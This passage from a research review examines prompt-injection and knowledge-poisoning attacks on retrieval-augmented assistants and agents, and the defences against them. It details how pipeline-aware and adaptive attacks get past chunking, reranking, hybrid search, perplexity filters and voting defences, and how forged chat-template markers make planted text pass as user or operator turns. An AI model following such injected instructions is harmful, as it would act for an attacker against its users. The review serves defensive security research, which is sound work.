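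The gradient attacks seem never to have worked in this setting, although the paper concludes that they fail before they reach the answering model. When the answering model received all ten candidates directly, with the edited product in tenth place, it recommended that product only 1–2% of the time. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that retrieval or reranking would stop a gradient attack that works on the answering model.

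Every target document already ranked in the top ten before it was edited, so the experiment shows whether a document keeps its high rank after someone tampers with it. In the usual injection case, a stranger's email on no particular topic would start much lower in the ranking. The results also depend on a single model, which the researchers chose partly because it was known to be vulnerable.

### Attacks built for the whole pipeline

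In June 2026, Nie and colleagues tested knowledge poisoning, where the attacker wants a wrong answer, on three question-answering collections and six language models. Three earlier attacks succeeded 84–96% of the time with a retriever alone, but 12–37% of the time with chunking and a reranker added.

They then built an attack that takes the extra stages into account. It tunes the text so that each piece can stand alone as a plausible answer wherever the cuts fall, and so that the pieces score well with a substitute reranker. Its success rate in the full pipeline was 89–96%. These are the results for GPT-4o on Natural Questions:

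| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 13% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| Pipeline-aware attack | 93% | 92% |

The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's chunk size, but the main version of the attack requires open models of the same general design as the victim's. Without such models, the attacker can query a reranker for scores instead.

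The researchers removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Tuning for retrieval alone was clearly far from enough, as that version succeeded 14% of the time, about as often as PoisonedRAG. The success rate was 56% without the reranker and 43% without the requirement for coherent chunks. The paper calls the reranker the most important part, but removing the coherence requirement reduced success more.

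Late chunking reduced the attack's success when chunks were small. In this method, the system embeds the whole document before splitting it, so each chunk's vector also reflects the text around it. With 128-character chunks, the attack succeeded 70–77% of the time under late chunking and 80–86% under ordinary chunking. With 512-character chunks, the difference mostly disappeared.

Hu and colleagues reached a similar result in February 2026 with a different method, training a small language model to write planted texts of about 30 words. During training, they split each text at a random point and based the model's reward on the more effective half. When Llama-3-8B answered questions about Harry Potter, the attack succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the best earlier method.

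The two papers disagree about rerankers, however. Hu and colleagues conclude that reranking has little effect, because adding a reranker reduced their attack from 88% to 78% and left the best earlier method at 55%. The most likely explanation is that their reranker mostly reordered passages that would have reached the model anyway, whereas the one in Nie and colleagues' pipeline dropped many candidates. If so, a reranker protects a system mainly by discarding candidates, and helps little when most of them still reach the model.

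Both papers plant false statements, which look like answers to the question. An instruction to forward a file doesn't look like an answer to a question about travel costs. A cross-encoder would probably rank it lower unless the attacker surrounds it with text that does look like one, though neither paper tests this.

### Hybrid retrieval

Keyword search works differently from both embeddings and rerankers. BM25 counts how often the query's words occur in a document, gives rare words more weight and corrects for document length. A word that doesn't appear adds nothing to the score, however close the document's meaning may be. *Semantic Chameleon*, from March 2026, combines the two kinds of search with this formula:

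score(q, d) = α · v(q, d) + (1 − α) · b(q, d)

Here v is the embedding similarity between query q and document d, b is the BM25 score, and α is the weight on similarity. For each query, the system first rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1. Without that step, BM25 could dominate because its scores have no upper limit.

Suppose a text tuned to the embedding model gets the highest possible similarity to the query but contains none of its words, while a legitimate document scores fairly well on both similarity and keyword match.

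| | Similarity | Keywords | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned text | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Honest document | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The tuned text ranks below the legitimate document in both cases, and would rank above it only if similarity had more than about 82% of the weight. But the tuned text would still reach the top five unless five legitimate documents ranked above it.

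Another common method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only the ranks, not the scores. A typical version gives a document 1/(60 + rank) for each list it appears in and adds the results. A tuned text that comes first in the embedding list but is missing from the keyword list gets 1/61. A benign document in the top 61 of both lists gets at least 2/121, which is slightly more, so it ranks above the tuned text.

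### A test of hybrid retrieval

The attacker in *Semantic Chameleon* plants two documents, one carrying the malicious content and the other mostly harmless but related to it in meaning. The researcher used gradients to tune both to an embedding model and placed them among 67,941 questions and answers from Security Stack Exchange, a computer security forum. With embedding search alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks (38%). With hybrid retrieval, the number fell to zero whether similarity had a weight of 30%, 50% or 70%. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

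Counting only complete pairs may make the defence look stronger than it is, because an injection payload usually needs only one document. With embedding search alone, at least one of the two documents appeared in 72% of attacks. The paper doesn't report this figure for hybrid retrieval.

The researcher also tried to get around the defence. Adding keywords to the documents failed in all 25 configurations tested, but when the researcher tuned the documents to both kinds of search at once, the pair reached the top five in all 25 trials at every weight. The paper still reports a success rate of 20–44% for this attack because success also requires stealth, meaning the planted documents must appear for fewer than 30% of harmless queries.

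| Attack and search method | Documents in collection | Pair retrieved | Pair retrieved and stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to embeddings, embedding search | 67,941 | 38% | 6% |
| Tuned to embeddings, hybrid search | 67,941 | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned to both, hybrid search | 2,000 | 100% | 20–44% |

The paper compares the 20–44% with the original 38% and concludes that hybrid retrieval makes attacks considerably harder. But the 38% doesn't include the stealth requirement. Whether that requirement is applied to both attacks or to neither, the attack tuned to both channels did better against hybrid retrieval than the original did against embedding search alone. Part of that increase probably comes from the smaller collection, which would have fewer legitimate documents that closely match the query.

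The paper advises giving similarity no more than half the weight, but its own results don't support this very well. The attack tuned to both channels did best, at 44%, when similarity had 30% of the weight, and worst, at 20%, when it had 70%. The attack tuned only to embeddings failed at every hybrid weight, so no result in these experiments favours a lower similarity weight.

Hybrid retrieval made no difference on Wikipedia articles. The researcher planted pairs of documents tuned to embeddings in a sample of 2,000 articles from the FEVER collection, and both documents reached the top five in all 25 trials at every hybrid weight. The paper records this as 0% success because the planted documents also appeared for 92–100% of the harmless test queries and so failed the stealth criterion. That result might still suit an attacker who wants to reach as many users as possible. The paper attributes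 it to FEVER's general vocabulary, in which security terms stand out. A sample of an encyclopedia may also contain few articles on bypassing authentication, which would leave the planted documents little competition.

In another test, the researcher put the planted pair directly into the prompt along with five harmless documents, and ran 15 scenarios on each of five models. Software counted an attack as successful if the output contained usable malicious instructions, and GPT-4o-mini separately judged whether the output was unsafe.

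| Model | Attack succeeded | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 46.7% (7 of 15) | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% (8 of 15) | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.3% (8 of 15) | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0% (9 of 15) | 6.7% |
| Llama 4 Instruct | 93.3% (14 of 15) | 93.3% |

Llama 4 looks more vulnerable than the rest. The other four are too close to rank, since seven successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 70%. The two measures also conflict. For example, the software found malicious instructions in nine of Claude Sonnet 4.6's outputs, but the judge rated only one of them unsafe. GPT-5.3 also ran with a setting that the researcher could not change and that makes its output more random.

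An attacker may not need to tune text to get it past hybrid retrieval. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted documents that copied the target query and added an injected instruction from a standard benchmark. Their hybrid system used reciprocal rank fusion to combine BM25 with latent semantic analysis, an older way of turning texts into vectors. With one planted document per query, that document reached the top ten for all 300 queries on SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, and for 89% of queries on NFCorpus, a medical collection. Planting five documents per query raised the NFCorpus figure to 91%.

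This seems to conflict with the failed keyword additions in *Semantic Chameleon*. But Sung and colleagues' planted documents contained the whole query, the collections held only about 5,200 and 3,600 documents, and the attack needed only one planted text in the top ten. A filter that rejects documents containing nearly all of a query's words removed the planted documents, but on NFCorpus it also halved ranking quality when there was no attack.

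### Agents that search repeatedly

The systems described so far search once and then answer. An agent can read the results, decide what is missing and search again, which gives it a chance to recover from a bad document. Choi, Kim and colleagues tested this in *KidnapRAG* (July 2026) on questions that need several steps to answer, using agents that ran on open models from 2024 and early 2025. Five earlier attacks produced the attacker's answer at most 10% of the time with WebThinker, a framework designed for reasoning models, and up to 46% of the time with ReAct, a simpler framework. When an attack failed, the agent typically noticed that the planted text conflicted with the question and went back to searching for the original subject.

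KidnapRAG uses a chain of documents. The first matches one of the agent's searches and directs the agent to a different search. Later documents keep the agent on the new path, and the last one contains the attacker's instruction. Only the attacker has written about the subject of the new searches, so after the first step the attacker's documents have almost no competition in the corpus.

This attack succeeded 23–78% of the time across four models and three question collections. It depended on spreading the documents over several searches. When the researchers merged the documents into one, the success rate on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 12% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 51% to 6% for QwQ-32B.

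The experiment doesn't show how easily an agent would find the first document in a real collection. The attacker could see the agent's searches and planted five documents for each one, all beginning with the exact search text. The researchers gave the earlier attacks the same help, so the comparison between attacks is fair. But they assumed the search system would index everything the attacker published. When the attacker couldn't see the agent's searches, the success rate with WebThinker was 23–38%.

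Filtering the results of every search helped some agents but not others. On HotpotQA, a filter called RAGDefender cut the attack's success rate from 51% to 10% for QwQ-32B and from 23% to 4% for a DeepSeek reasoning model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate rose from 39% to 47%.

### How much of a barrier retrieval is

Chang and colleagues got near-perfect retrieval rates when they tuned each trigger to a known question and embedding similarity was the only obstacle. Most of the near-total failures come from attacks that met a stage their designers had ignored. When researchers redesigned an attack for the stage that had stopped it, it regained most or all of its success. Chunking, reranking and keyword search therefore seem to protect well against copied or careless payloads, but much less well against an attacker who expects them.

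The attacker still has to guess what the user will ask, but guessing part of the question may be enough. Sung and colleagues looked at 162 SciFact queries with at least eight useful words each. Planted texts containing two of those words, picked at random, reached the top ten for 39.5% of the queries, and texts containing four reached it for 89.5%. The collections were small, though, and the attacker planted five texts per query.

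Collection size seems to matter much more when the attacker knows only the topic of a query than when the attacker knows the query itself. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) report that PoisonedRAG texts were always retrieved for the queries they were written for. For other queries on the same topic, the rate was 90.8% in a collection of 10,000 documents and 9.6% in one of 100,000. The rate for an attack designed to cover a whole topic fell from 93.7% at 10,000 documents to 9.2% at 500,000. Chang and colleagues, who targeted known questions, found that collection size had little effect.

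Comparing a query with every document is slow, so many large systems use an approximate index called HNSW, which links similar documents in a graph and follows the links towards the query. This can work against the attacker, because the search visits only part of the graph and may never reach a planted text that would have ranked high. With a million documents, the topic-wide attack's retrieval rate was 17.4 percentage points lower with HNSW than with an exact search, even for the queries the attacker had tuned it to.

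Chen and colleagues then designed planted documents to lie close together, so that a search that finds one leads to others. In tests on two million Wikipedia documents, the system retrieved at least one planted document for more than 72% of queries the attacker had not seen. The attack changed the final answer as intended in at most 31% of cases, so it often failed even after a planted document was retrieved.

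For the office assistant, this makes predictable questions the main concern. Hundreds of employees will ask in similar words how to claim travel costs, and an attacker can anticipate that much more easily than an unusual question about one contract. None of these experiments tests an injected instruction against chunking, hybrid retrieval and a reranker together when the attacker has to guess the question, so there is no good estimate of how often a well-prepared payload would get through a complete system.

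## Detecting documents written to fool a retriever

Hybrid retrieval and rerankers sometimes block tuned text as a side effect of how they rank. Detectors look for traces the tuning may leave: unnatural wording, similarity to the query that depends on a few tokens, or retrieval by a strange mix of queries. These traces relate to how the text got retrieved, so they differ from the evidence used by detectors that look for instructions.

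Legitimate documents can show the same traces, and they far outnumber planted ones. Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents contains one planted email, and a detector catches all planted text but also flags 1% of legitimate documents. It would flag the email and about 1,000 legitimate documents. Checking only the few documents retrieved for each query produces fewer false alarms, but each false alarm may remove a document the user needed.

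### Unnatural wording

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* describes gradient-tuned passages of 50 tokens that often mix scripts and languages. Perplexity filtering relies on this oddness. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. The filter rejects documents whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

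Chang and colleagues tested this on FiQA, using GPT-2 to score 100 planted and 100 legitimate documents. The planted documents initially averaged 154.1 and the legitimate ones 46.6, a gap that seemed usable for detection. After the attacker adapted, the planted documents' average fell to 14.4 and the attack still worked. A threshold low enough to catch them would also reject most legitimate documents.

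The gap isn't reliable even without adaptation. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) added gradient-tuned tokens to ordinary documents and measured the perplexity of the result, also with GPT-2. The unaltered documents had a perplexity of 143.

| Retriever the attack targeted | Natural Questions | FiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 989 | 274 |
| ANCE | 5,726 | 466 |
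| GTE Large | 224 | 113 |
| Multilingual E5 | 113 | 86 |

In three of the eight cases, the tampered documents looked more natural than the originals. Documents containing a copy of the query scored 100–119, and those rewritten by a language model trained for the attack scored 53–74. Thresholds may not carry over either, since a threshold of 100 would separate the two averages in Chang and colleagues' first test but would reject the average honest document here.

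Newer attacks produce more natural text. On FiQA, Li and Lupart measured an average perplexity of 159 for documents made by their embedding-space method and 6,072 for HotFlip's. On Quora, a collection of similar questions, a perplexity filter did poorly at separating their documents from genuine ones. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites an even worse result from the original PoisonedRAG experiments, where the filter did worse than chance. In a random pair of one planted and one genuine document, the planted one had the higher perplexity only 25% of the time on Natural Questions and 12% on MS MARCO.

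Honest text can have high perplexity when it contains code, part numbers or specialist terms. *Semantic Chameleon* gives typical values of 20–40 for web text and 50–80 for technical documentation, so a filter calibrated on emails might reject a company's server manual. Averaging over a whole document can also make a filter miss malicious text. If 190 tokens each have a probability of 1/30 and ten odd ones each have a probability of 1/10,000, the perplexity rises only from 30 to about 40. Scoring fragments separately would make the odd tokens easier to detect, but according to *Semantic Chameleon*, an earlier defence that did this had limited effect on technical collections.

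### Rewording the question

Query paraphrasing rewrites the user's question before the search. The assumption is that a trigger tuned to one wording will match a different wording less well, while a legitimate document on the subject will still match.

Chang and colleagues tested five rewordings of each query as a defence. On eight of the 11 BEIR collections, the planted text still reached the top five more than 90% of the time. Rewording helped most on TREC-COVID, where the rate fell to about 44%, roughly half its level in the main experiment. On MS MARCO, the rate fell only from 69.8% to 67.9%. An attacker who expected rewording raised the MS MARCO rate to 79.1%, higher than with no defence, and the researchers report that adapting in this way restored the attack on every collection.

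Rewording can also make the retriever miss the right document. A careless paraphrase could drop an error code or form number, which may be the only thing linking a question to the page that answers it.

### Similarity that depends on a few tokens

Token masking hides part of a document and recomputes its similarity to the query, on the assumption that similarity will drop much more for planted text than for ordinary text. An ordinary page about travel claims usually discusses its subject throughout, while an injected instruction with a ten-token trigger may get nearly all its similarity from those ten tokens.

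Masking random tokens rarely covers enough of the trigger to stop retrieval. When Chang and colleagues masked ten random tokens in planted FiQA documents, the retriever still placed every document in the top five. Masking the exact trigger tokens noticeably reduced retrieval, but a defender would have to know which tokens to mask. Trigger tokens can appear anywhere in the text, and many are ordinary words such as "business". The researchers report no separate adaptive test for masking, but an attacker had no need to adapt to random masking, since it blocked none of the documents.

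RAGMask, one of Pathmanathan and colleagues' two defences, masks each short segment of a document in turn to find the important tokens. It discards any segment whose masking lowers the document's similarity to the query by more than a set amount, then ranks the documents again using what remains. For example, a document might score 0.80. Masking one segment lowers the score to 0.50, while masking any other barely changes it. If the limit is a drop of 0.10, RAGMask removes that one segment and ranks the document by its new score of 0.50.

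Their other defence, RAGPart, splits each document into fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings in groups. It searches once with each set of groups and keeps the documents that appear most often. Five fragments can form ten different groups of three. If two fragments contain tuned tokens, nine groups include at least one of them, but only three include both. The researchers assume that averaging dilutes a single tuned fragment enough to make it harmless, which would leave only three of the ten groups compromised.

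RAGPart and RAGMask both reduced retrieval of planted documents in tests with two collections, four retrievers and four kinds of attack. RAGPart blocked slightly more of them, while RAGMask did less damage to ordinary searches. The tests resemble prompt injection because the attacker tried to get randomly chosen, irrelevant documents retrieved. Neither defence can catch a planted document that is about the question, because its similarity to the question comes from the whole text. The researchers argue that an attack tailored to RAGPart would be hard to build, but they did not try.

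An honest document, such as a supplier directory, might fail this kind of test. A question about one supplier matches one line of the directory, so hiding that line removes nearly all the similarity. RAGMask would then rank the directory lower, even though the hidden line answers the question.

Some detectors examine the retrieval scores instead of the tokens. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested one that makes the system decline to answer when the scores look abnormal. With one planted passage among the five retrieved, it intercepted 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's target. When all five were planted, it intercepted none, probably because there were no legitimate passages left to compare them with.

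### ProGRank

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, use the same weakness to rerank candidates without changing their text. Their method, from March 2026, tests whether small disturbances change how the embedding model arrives at a passage's score. It works as follows:

1. The system retrieves candidates and records each one's cosine similarity to the query.
2. It disturbs each candidate 20 times. Each time, it hides about 10% of the passage's tokens at random and switches off random parts of the embedding model.
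3. For each disturbed version, it computes a gradient showing how the similarity would respond to small changes in a few of the embedding model's own parameters.
4. It calculates two instability signals from the 20 gradients, one for whether they agree in direction and one for how far they stray from their average.
5. It converts both signals into penalties, subtracts them from the similarity and ranks the candidates again.

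The agreement signal is

consistency = ‖average gradient‖ / √(average of ‖gradient‖²)

Consistency equals 1 when all the gradients are identical and falls towards 0 as they cancel out, and the penalty grows as it falls. If two runs both give (3, 4), consistency is 1. If they give (5, 0) and (0, 5), the average is (2.5, 2.5), whose length is about 3.5, and consistency is about 0.71.

The other signal, dispersion risk, divides each gradient's distance from the average by the length of the average. It gives most weight to the runs whose gradients are furthest from the average, so occasional large deviations matter even if most runs give similar gradients. Text that relies on a few tuned tokens should produce such deviations, because only some runs hide those tokens.

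The final score is

new score = similarity − w × (consistency penalty + dispersion penalty)

The weight w is meant to concentrate the penalties on high-scoring candidates, the only ones that can reach the top-K. The formula does this only weakly. It passes the difference between a candidate's cosine similarity and a reference value through a curve that equals 0.5 at zero, and these differences are small, so w stays near 0.5. A candidate 0.3 above the reference gets a weight of 0.57, and one 0.3 below gets 0.43.

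Yin and colleagues tested three gradient-based knowledge-poisoning attacks on three collections. They counted an attack as successful when the answer contained the attacker's claim and not the correct one.

| Collection | Attack | No defence | ProGRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 94.0% | 3.2% |
| HotpotQA | LIAR-RAG | 73.9% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | Joint-GCG | 96.6% | 0% |
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 61.2% | 0% |
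| Natural Questions | LIAR-RAG | 52.2% | 0% |
| Natural Questions | Joint-GCG | 90.0% | 0% |
| MS MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 89.0% | 0% |
| MS MARCO | LIAR-RAG | 58.7% | 1.1% |
| MS MARCO | Joint-GCG | 92.0% | 0% |

The ProGRank figures are averages over three retrievers (Contriever, DPR and BGE) and three small open language models, so readers cannot tell from them whether one retriever is less well protected. The paper gives an overall average of 3.3% for MS MARCO, although the three entries for that collection average 0.4%. A language model acting as judge found no successful attacks on any collection.

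Without an attack, the defense's effect on answer quality varied by collection, each scored on a different 0-to-1 scale. Quality fell by nearly a third on HotpotQA, from 0.440 to 0.304. It fell from 0.235 to 0.202 on MS MARCO and rose from 0.175 to 0.225 on Natural Questions, both with wide error margins. HotpotQA questions often depend on specific names, so legitimate passages there may also rely on a few tokens, although the paper doesn't test this. The whole process took 4.7 seconds per query. GRADA, a graph-based reranker, took 0.9 seconds and held the average success of the same attacks to 3–9%.

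ProGRank also did well against attacks adapted to evade it. Their average success rate was 3.0% on HotpotQA, 1.6% on Natural Questions and 4.9% on MS MARCO. But all the attacks in the main comparison tuned tokens with gradients. The experiments don't cover fluent planted text that is recognisably about the query, like *VerTox*'s, which should look more stable under small disturbances. They also used only 50 honest passages per query instead of a full collection.

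### A document returned for an odd set of queries

An attacker may want a document to appear for one sensitive question and otherwise stay out of sight. *Semantic Chameleon* proposes a measure of this called the query pattern differential:

QPD(d) = sensitive frequency / (sensitive frequency + benign frequency)

The two frequencies are how often the retriever returns document d for sensitive queries and for ordinary ones. A score near 1 means that the document appears almost only for sensitive queries. The numbers in this example are invented:

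| Document | Share of sensitive queries returning it | Share of ordinary queries returning it | QPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text on bypassing a login | 18% | 2% | 0.90 |
| Travel-claims page | 1% | 9% | 0.10 |
| Emergency-access manual | 12% | 0% | 1.00 |

The legitimate manual scores higher than the planted text because administrators need it only for sensitive questions. The measure would also miss an email planted to appear when employees ask about travel costs, because those queries are ordinary and the email would score close to 0.

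The defender needs query logs and a way to decide which queries are sensitive. A new document has no retrieval history, so the first retrieval that could reveal it may also be the one that does the harm. Scores based on one or two retrievals are unreliable, because a document retrieved only once, for a sensitive query, already scores 1.

The paper labels its detection results exploratory. It reports F1, which combines the share of planted documents caught with the share of flagged documents that were planted, and is 1 for a perfect detector. QPD scored 0.632 on FEVER's Wikipedia articles but only 0.171 on Security Stack Exchange. With a threshold that flags 0.01% of honest documents, it caught 66.7% of planted documents on FEVER and 16.7% on the security forum. A detector based on rare keywords dropped from 0.400 on FEVER to 0.010 on the forum, because honest security posts use many of the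 same words as attacks.

QPD's better result on FEVER is puzzling. The planted documents there were retrieved for at least half of the harmless queries, so the formula would give them scores between 0.50 and 0.67, not near 1. The paper's estimate of fewer than ten alerts a day is also uncertain. Its figures, 6.8 and 9.7, are exactly 0.01% of the number of documents in each collection, so the estimate seems to be based on the system scoring every document once a day. The paper reports no test of QPD against an attacker trying to keep the score low.

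### Training the retriever on planted passages

Another approach is to train the embedding model to rank planted text lower. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable (2026)* groups this training with other defences that act during retrieval, before any text reaches the answering model.

Li and Lupart made one adversarial document for each of 7,000 genuine query–document pairs and trained the SimLM retriever to treat them as wrong answers. The attack's success rate fell by an average of 7.9% in relative terms, which would take a 50% success rate to about 46%. Ranking quality didn't suffer. They used the same attack for training and testing, and they describe the experiment as preliminary.

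Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, trained a small embedding model on false rewrites of genuine passages. The training loss for each query was

loss = max(0, planted similarity − genuine similarity + 0.2)

Training adjusts the model until the genuine passage scores at least 0.2 higher than the rewrite. If the genuine passage starts at 0.70 and the rewrite at 0.65, the loss is 0.15.

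When 10% of the samples were poisoned, training reduced attack success on Natural Questions from 10.1% to 7.2%. When 5% were poisoned, success rose from 6.1% to 9.1% after training. There were too few queries to conclude much from these changes. Some conditions had as few as 33 queries that an attacker could have affected, and two and three successes out of 33 would give 6.1% and 9.1%. The study also excluded gradient-tuned text and injected instructions, so it doesn't show whether training would work against either.

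RAGuard's other layer makes the model answer once with all the retrieved passages, then again with each passage left out in turn. It discards the passage whose removal changes the answer most or makes the model markedly more certain. With five passages, this takes six model runs before the final answer. It blocked every attack in Kumar and colleagues' tests, which planted at most one of the retrieved passages per query. It can also discard a legitimate passage if no other passage contains the necessary fact.

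If two planted passages agree, removing either one changes little, which the researchers call the method's central weakness. Yin and colleagues included an earlier version of RAGuard in their comparison, where PoisonedRAG planted five passages per query. Their three attacks still had an average success rate of 38% on both HotpotQA and MS MARCO and 30% on Natural Questions.

### Answering from each passage separately

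RobustRAG, a 2024 method, limits how much a planted passage can influence the answer once it has been retrieved. *RAGSentinel (2026)* describes the method as having the model answer from each retrieved passage separately, then combining the answers, for example by their keywords. As a simplified example, suppose four retrieved pages say employees must submit claims within 30 days, and a planted email tells the model to say claims are closed. The email can affect only one of the five answers, so if the system keeps only keywords found in at least three, it drops "closed".

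Isolation allows a mathematical guarantee that, under certain conditions, the system will answer correctly as long as the number of malicious passages stays within a set limit, even if the attacker knows the defence. Pathmanathan and colleagues object that these conditions are often unrealistic, because enough of the retrieved passages must each answer the question alone. If only one honest document mentions an obscure supplier, its answer is outvoted just as a planted one would be. *PRA-RAG (2026)* also criticises the need to run the model several times for each question.

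Dahal and Xiong tested an adaptation of RobustRAG's keyword method in October 2026, with Llama-3-8B answering from five passages. With one planted passage on Natural Questions, 20% of answers endorsed the attacker's claim, compared with 42% without a defence. On HotpotQA, 38% of the answers with a clear verdict endorsed it, about the same as the 35% without a defence. HotpotQA questions typically need facts from two passages, which a model reading one at a time cannot combine. With five planted passages, the attacker supplies every passage, so no vote can help, and the rates were 57% and 71%.

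The same study shows how much the results depend on what counts as a successful attack. It also tested TrustRAG, which filters the retrieved passages and resolves conflicts between them. When every answer containing the attacker's text counted as a success for the attacker, TrustRAG appeared to give no net benefit on HotpotQA with one planted passage, because it stopped 20 such answers and introduced 20 new ones. The researchers then read all 40 cases and confirmed 16 of the improvements but only six of the new failures. In the other 14 apparent failures, the model mentioned the attacker's claim only to question or reject it.

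### Attackers who know the defence

Combining several checks doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who knows about them. TriShieldRAG screens documents when they enter the collection, reranks retrieved passages by estimated trustworthiness, and has models from three developers vote on the answer. In Mohanty and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 79% to 1%. An adaptive attacker then changed only the planted documents' formatting and got all 500 past the screening. On Natural Questions, this attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it.

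The vote failed because all three models read the same passages. Their agreement reached 0.96 on a scale up to 1 while attack success approached 99%. The researchers conclude that independence comes from isolating passages, not from using models from different developers. They had expected the defence to hold until half of the retrieved passages were planted, but on one collection it failed when about 21% were.

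Adaptive attacks have removed most or all of the effect of perplexity filtering, query paraphrasing and TriShieldRAG's screening. ProGRank kept most of its protection, though the only test was its designers' own. The studies of RAGMask, RAGPart, QPD and RAGuard report no attack designed to evade these defenses. Mohanty and colleagues point out the same gap for FilterRAG, which uses statistical properties of passages, and RevPRAG, which examines the answering model's internal activity.

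## Forged chat markers and why they affect model families differently

Once a payload reaches the prompt, its attack fragment has to get the model to obey. One way is to copy the markers that the system uses to separate speakers, so that the planted text looks as if the user or the system's operator wrote it.

### How a chat template marks the speaker

Early users of language models typed labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts so that the model would answer a question instead of adding more questions. Ye and colleagues recount that developers later replaced these labels with formal markers that software inserts automatically. In a typical template, each turn has an opening marker, the name of the role, the message, and a closing marker. Other markers may enclose a tool's output or the model's reasoning.

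Most of these markers are reserved tokens, vocabulary entries kept for structure. Like word fragments, each has its own learned vector, but during chat training it appears only at real boundaries.

Developers choose their own markers and train their models on them, so each family learns a different set. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these sets. Phi-4's turn markers resemble Qwen's, but Phi-4 adds a third marker between the role name and the message. Gemma-3's template has only a user role and a model role, so a system message appears as a user turn and a tool message disappears.

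A forgery works because the tokenizer, the software that turns text into tokens, typically looks for markers before splitting the rest of the text into word fragments. If a retrieved email contains the characters of a marker, the tokenizer may convert them into the reserved token. The email then seems to end early and to be followed by a new message from someone with more authority. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) examined 256 tokenizers from widely downloaded open models and found that, by default, all of them converted marker text inside a user message into reserved tokens.

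### ChatInject

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured how much forged markers add to an injected command by placing the same words in a tool's output both as plain text and inside forged turns. The tests used two benchmarks. InjecAgent shows an agent a single simulated tool response, while AgentDojo runs complete tasks, which in this study involved Slack, travel booking and banking.

On AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across six open models rose from 5.18% with plain text to 32.05% with the model's own markers. On InjecAgent it rose from 15.13% to 45.90%. The AgentDojo results by model also show what happened when the attacker used another family's template:

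| Model | Plain text | Own family's markers | Other families' markers, average | Other families' markers, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% | 27.7% | 47.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% | 4.1% | 10.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% | 7.4% | 11.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 7.9% | 15.5% |
| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% | 2.5% | 6.7% |

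Markers from the wrong model family usually helped a little on AgentDojo, but much less than the right ones. On InjecAgent they often did worse than no markers. Llama 4's rate there was 50.1% with plain text and 14.0% to 40.5% with other families' markers. The exceptions mostly involve templates that resemble each other. Kimi K2's markers worked almost as well on Qwen3 as Qwen3's own, and those two templates scored as close on the researchers' similarity measure. Grok-2's template, which has little more than a light separator between turns, transferred poorly. Even its own markers barely raised Grok-2's rate on InjecAgent, from 16.5% to 17.7%.

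Three commercial models with unpublished templates were also vulnerable. GPT-oss markers raised the success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6.4% to 40.1%. Grok-2 markers raised the rate against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%, but Gemma-3 markers raised the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 8.2% to 10.3%. Chang, Jun and Lee infer that many closed models use templates similar to those of their open relatives. But they reached every model through a hosted service and couldn't see whether the forged markers arrived as reserved tokens, so the markers may have worked as ordinary text.

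An attacker who doesn't know which model an assistant uses can include several families' markers at once. This mixture worked better than plain text in tests on each of Qwen3, GPT-oss and Llama 4. Its results also varied less than those from using one randomly chosen family's markers, which work well only when that family matches the model.

In another version, GPT-4.1 wrote a seven-turn conversation in which a fake user and a fake assistant gradually agree to the command. With forged markers around each turn, the conversation succeeded 80.5% of the time against Qwen3, compared with 60.9% as plain text. But against Kimi K2, the conversation did worse than a single command inside forged turns, succeeding 13.9% of the time compared with 29.3%.

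These results show that forged markers work, but they don't explain why. A forged marker differs from plain text in both its characters and the token the model receives. Replacing the markers' letters with lookalike Unicode characters reduced success to roughly the plain-text level on Qwen3, GPT-oss and Llama 4. Because the replacement changed both the characters and the tokens, the test can't show which change caused the drop.

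### The same characters as different tokens

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) kept the characters fixed and varied the tokens. In Qwen3, the marker that opens a turn can reach the model as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones, and both decode to the same text. The attacker controls only the characters. The tokenizer runs on the server, so the server's operator decides which tokens the model receives.

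Comparing the two versions directly would be slightly unfair, because splitting the markers also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer. Unusual tokenization can change a model's behaviour by itself. The researchers therefore made a matched control that keeps the reserved tokens but splits ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result. If splitting the markers adds 16 tokens to a prompt, the control also adds 16. The split version and the control then have the same characters and the same length, and differ only in whether the markers are reserved tokens. The effect of the reserved tokens is

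gap = success rate with matched control − success rate with split markers

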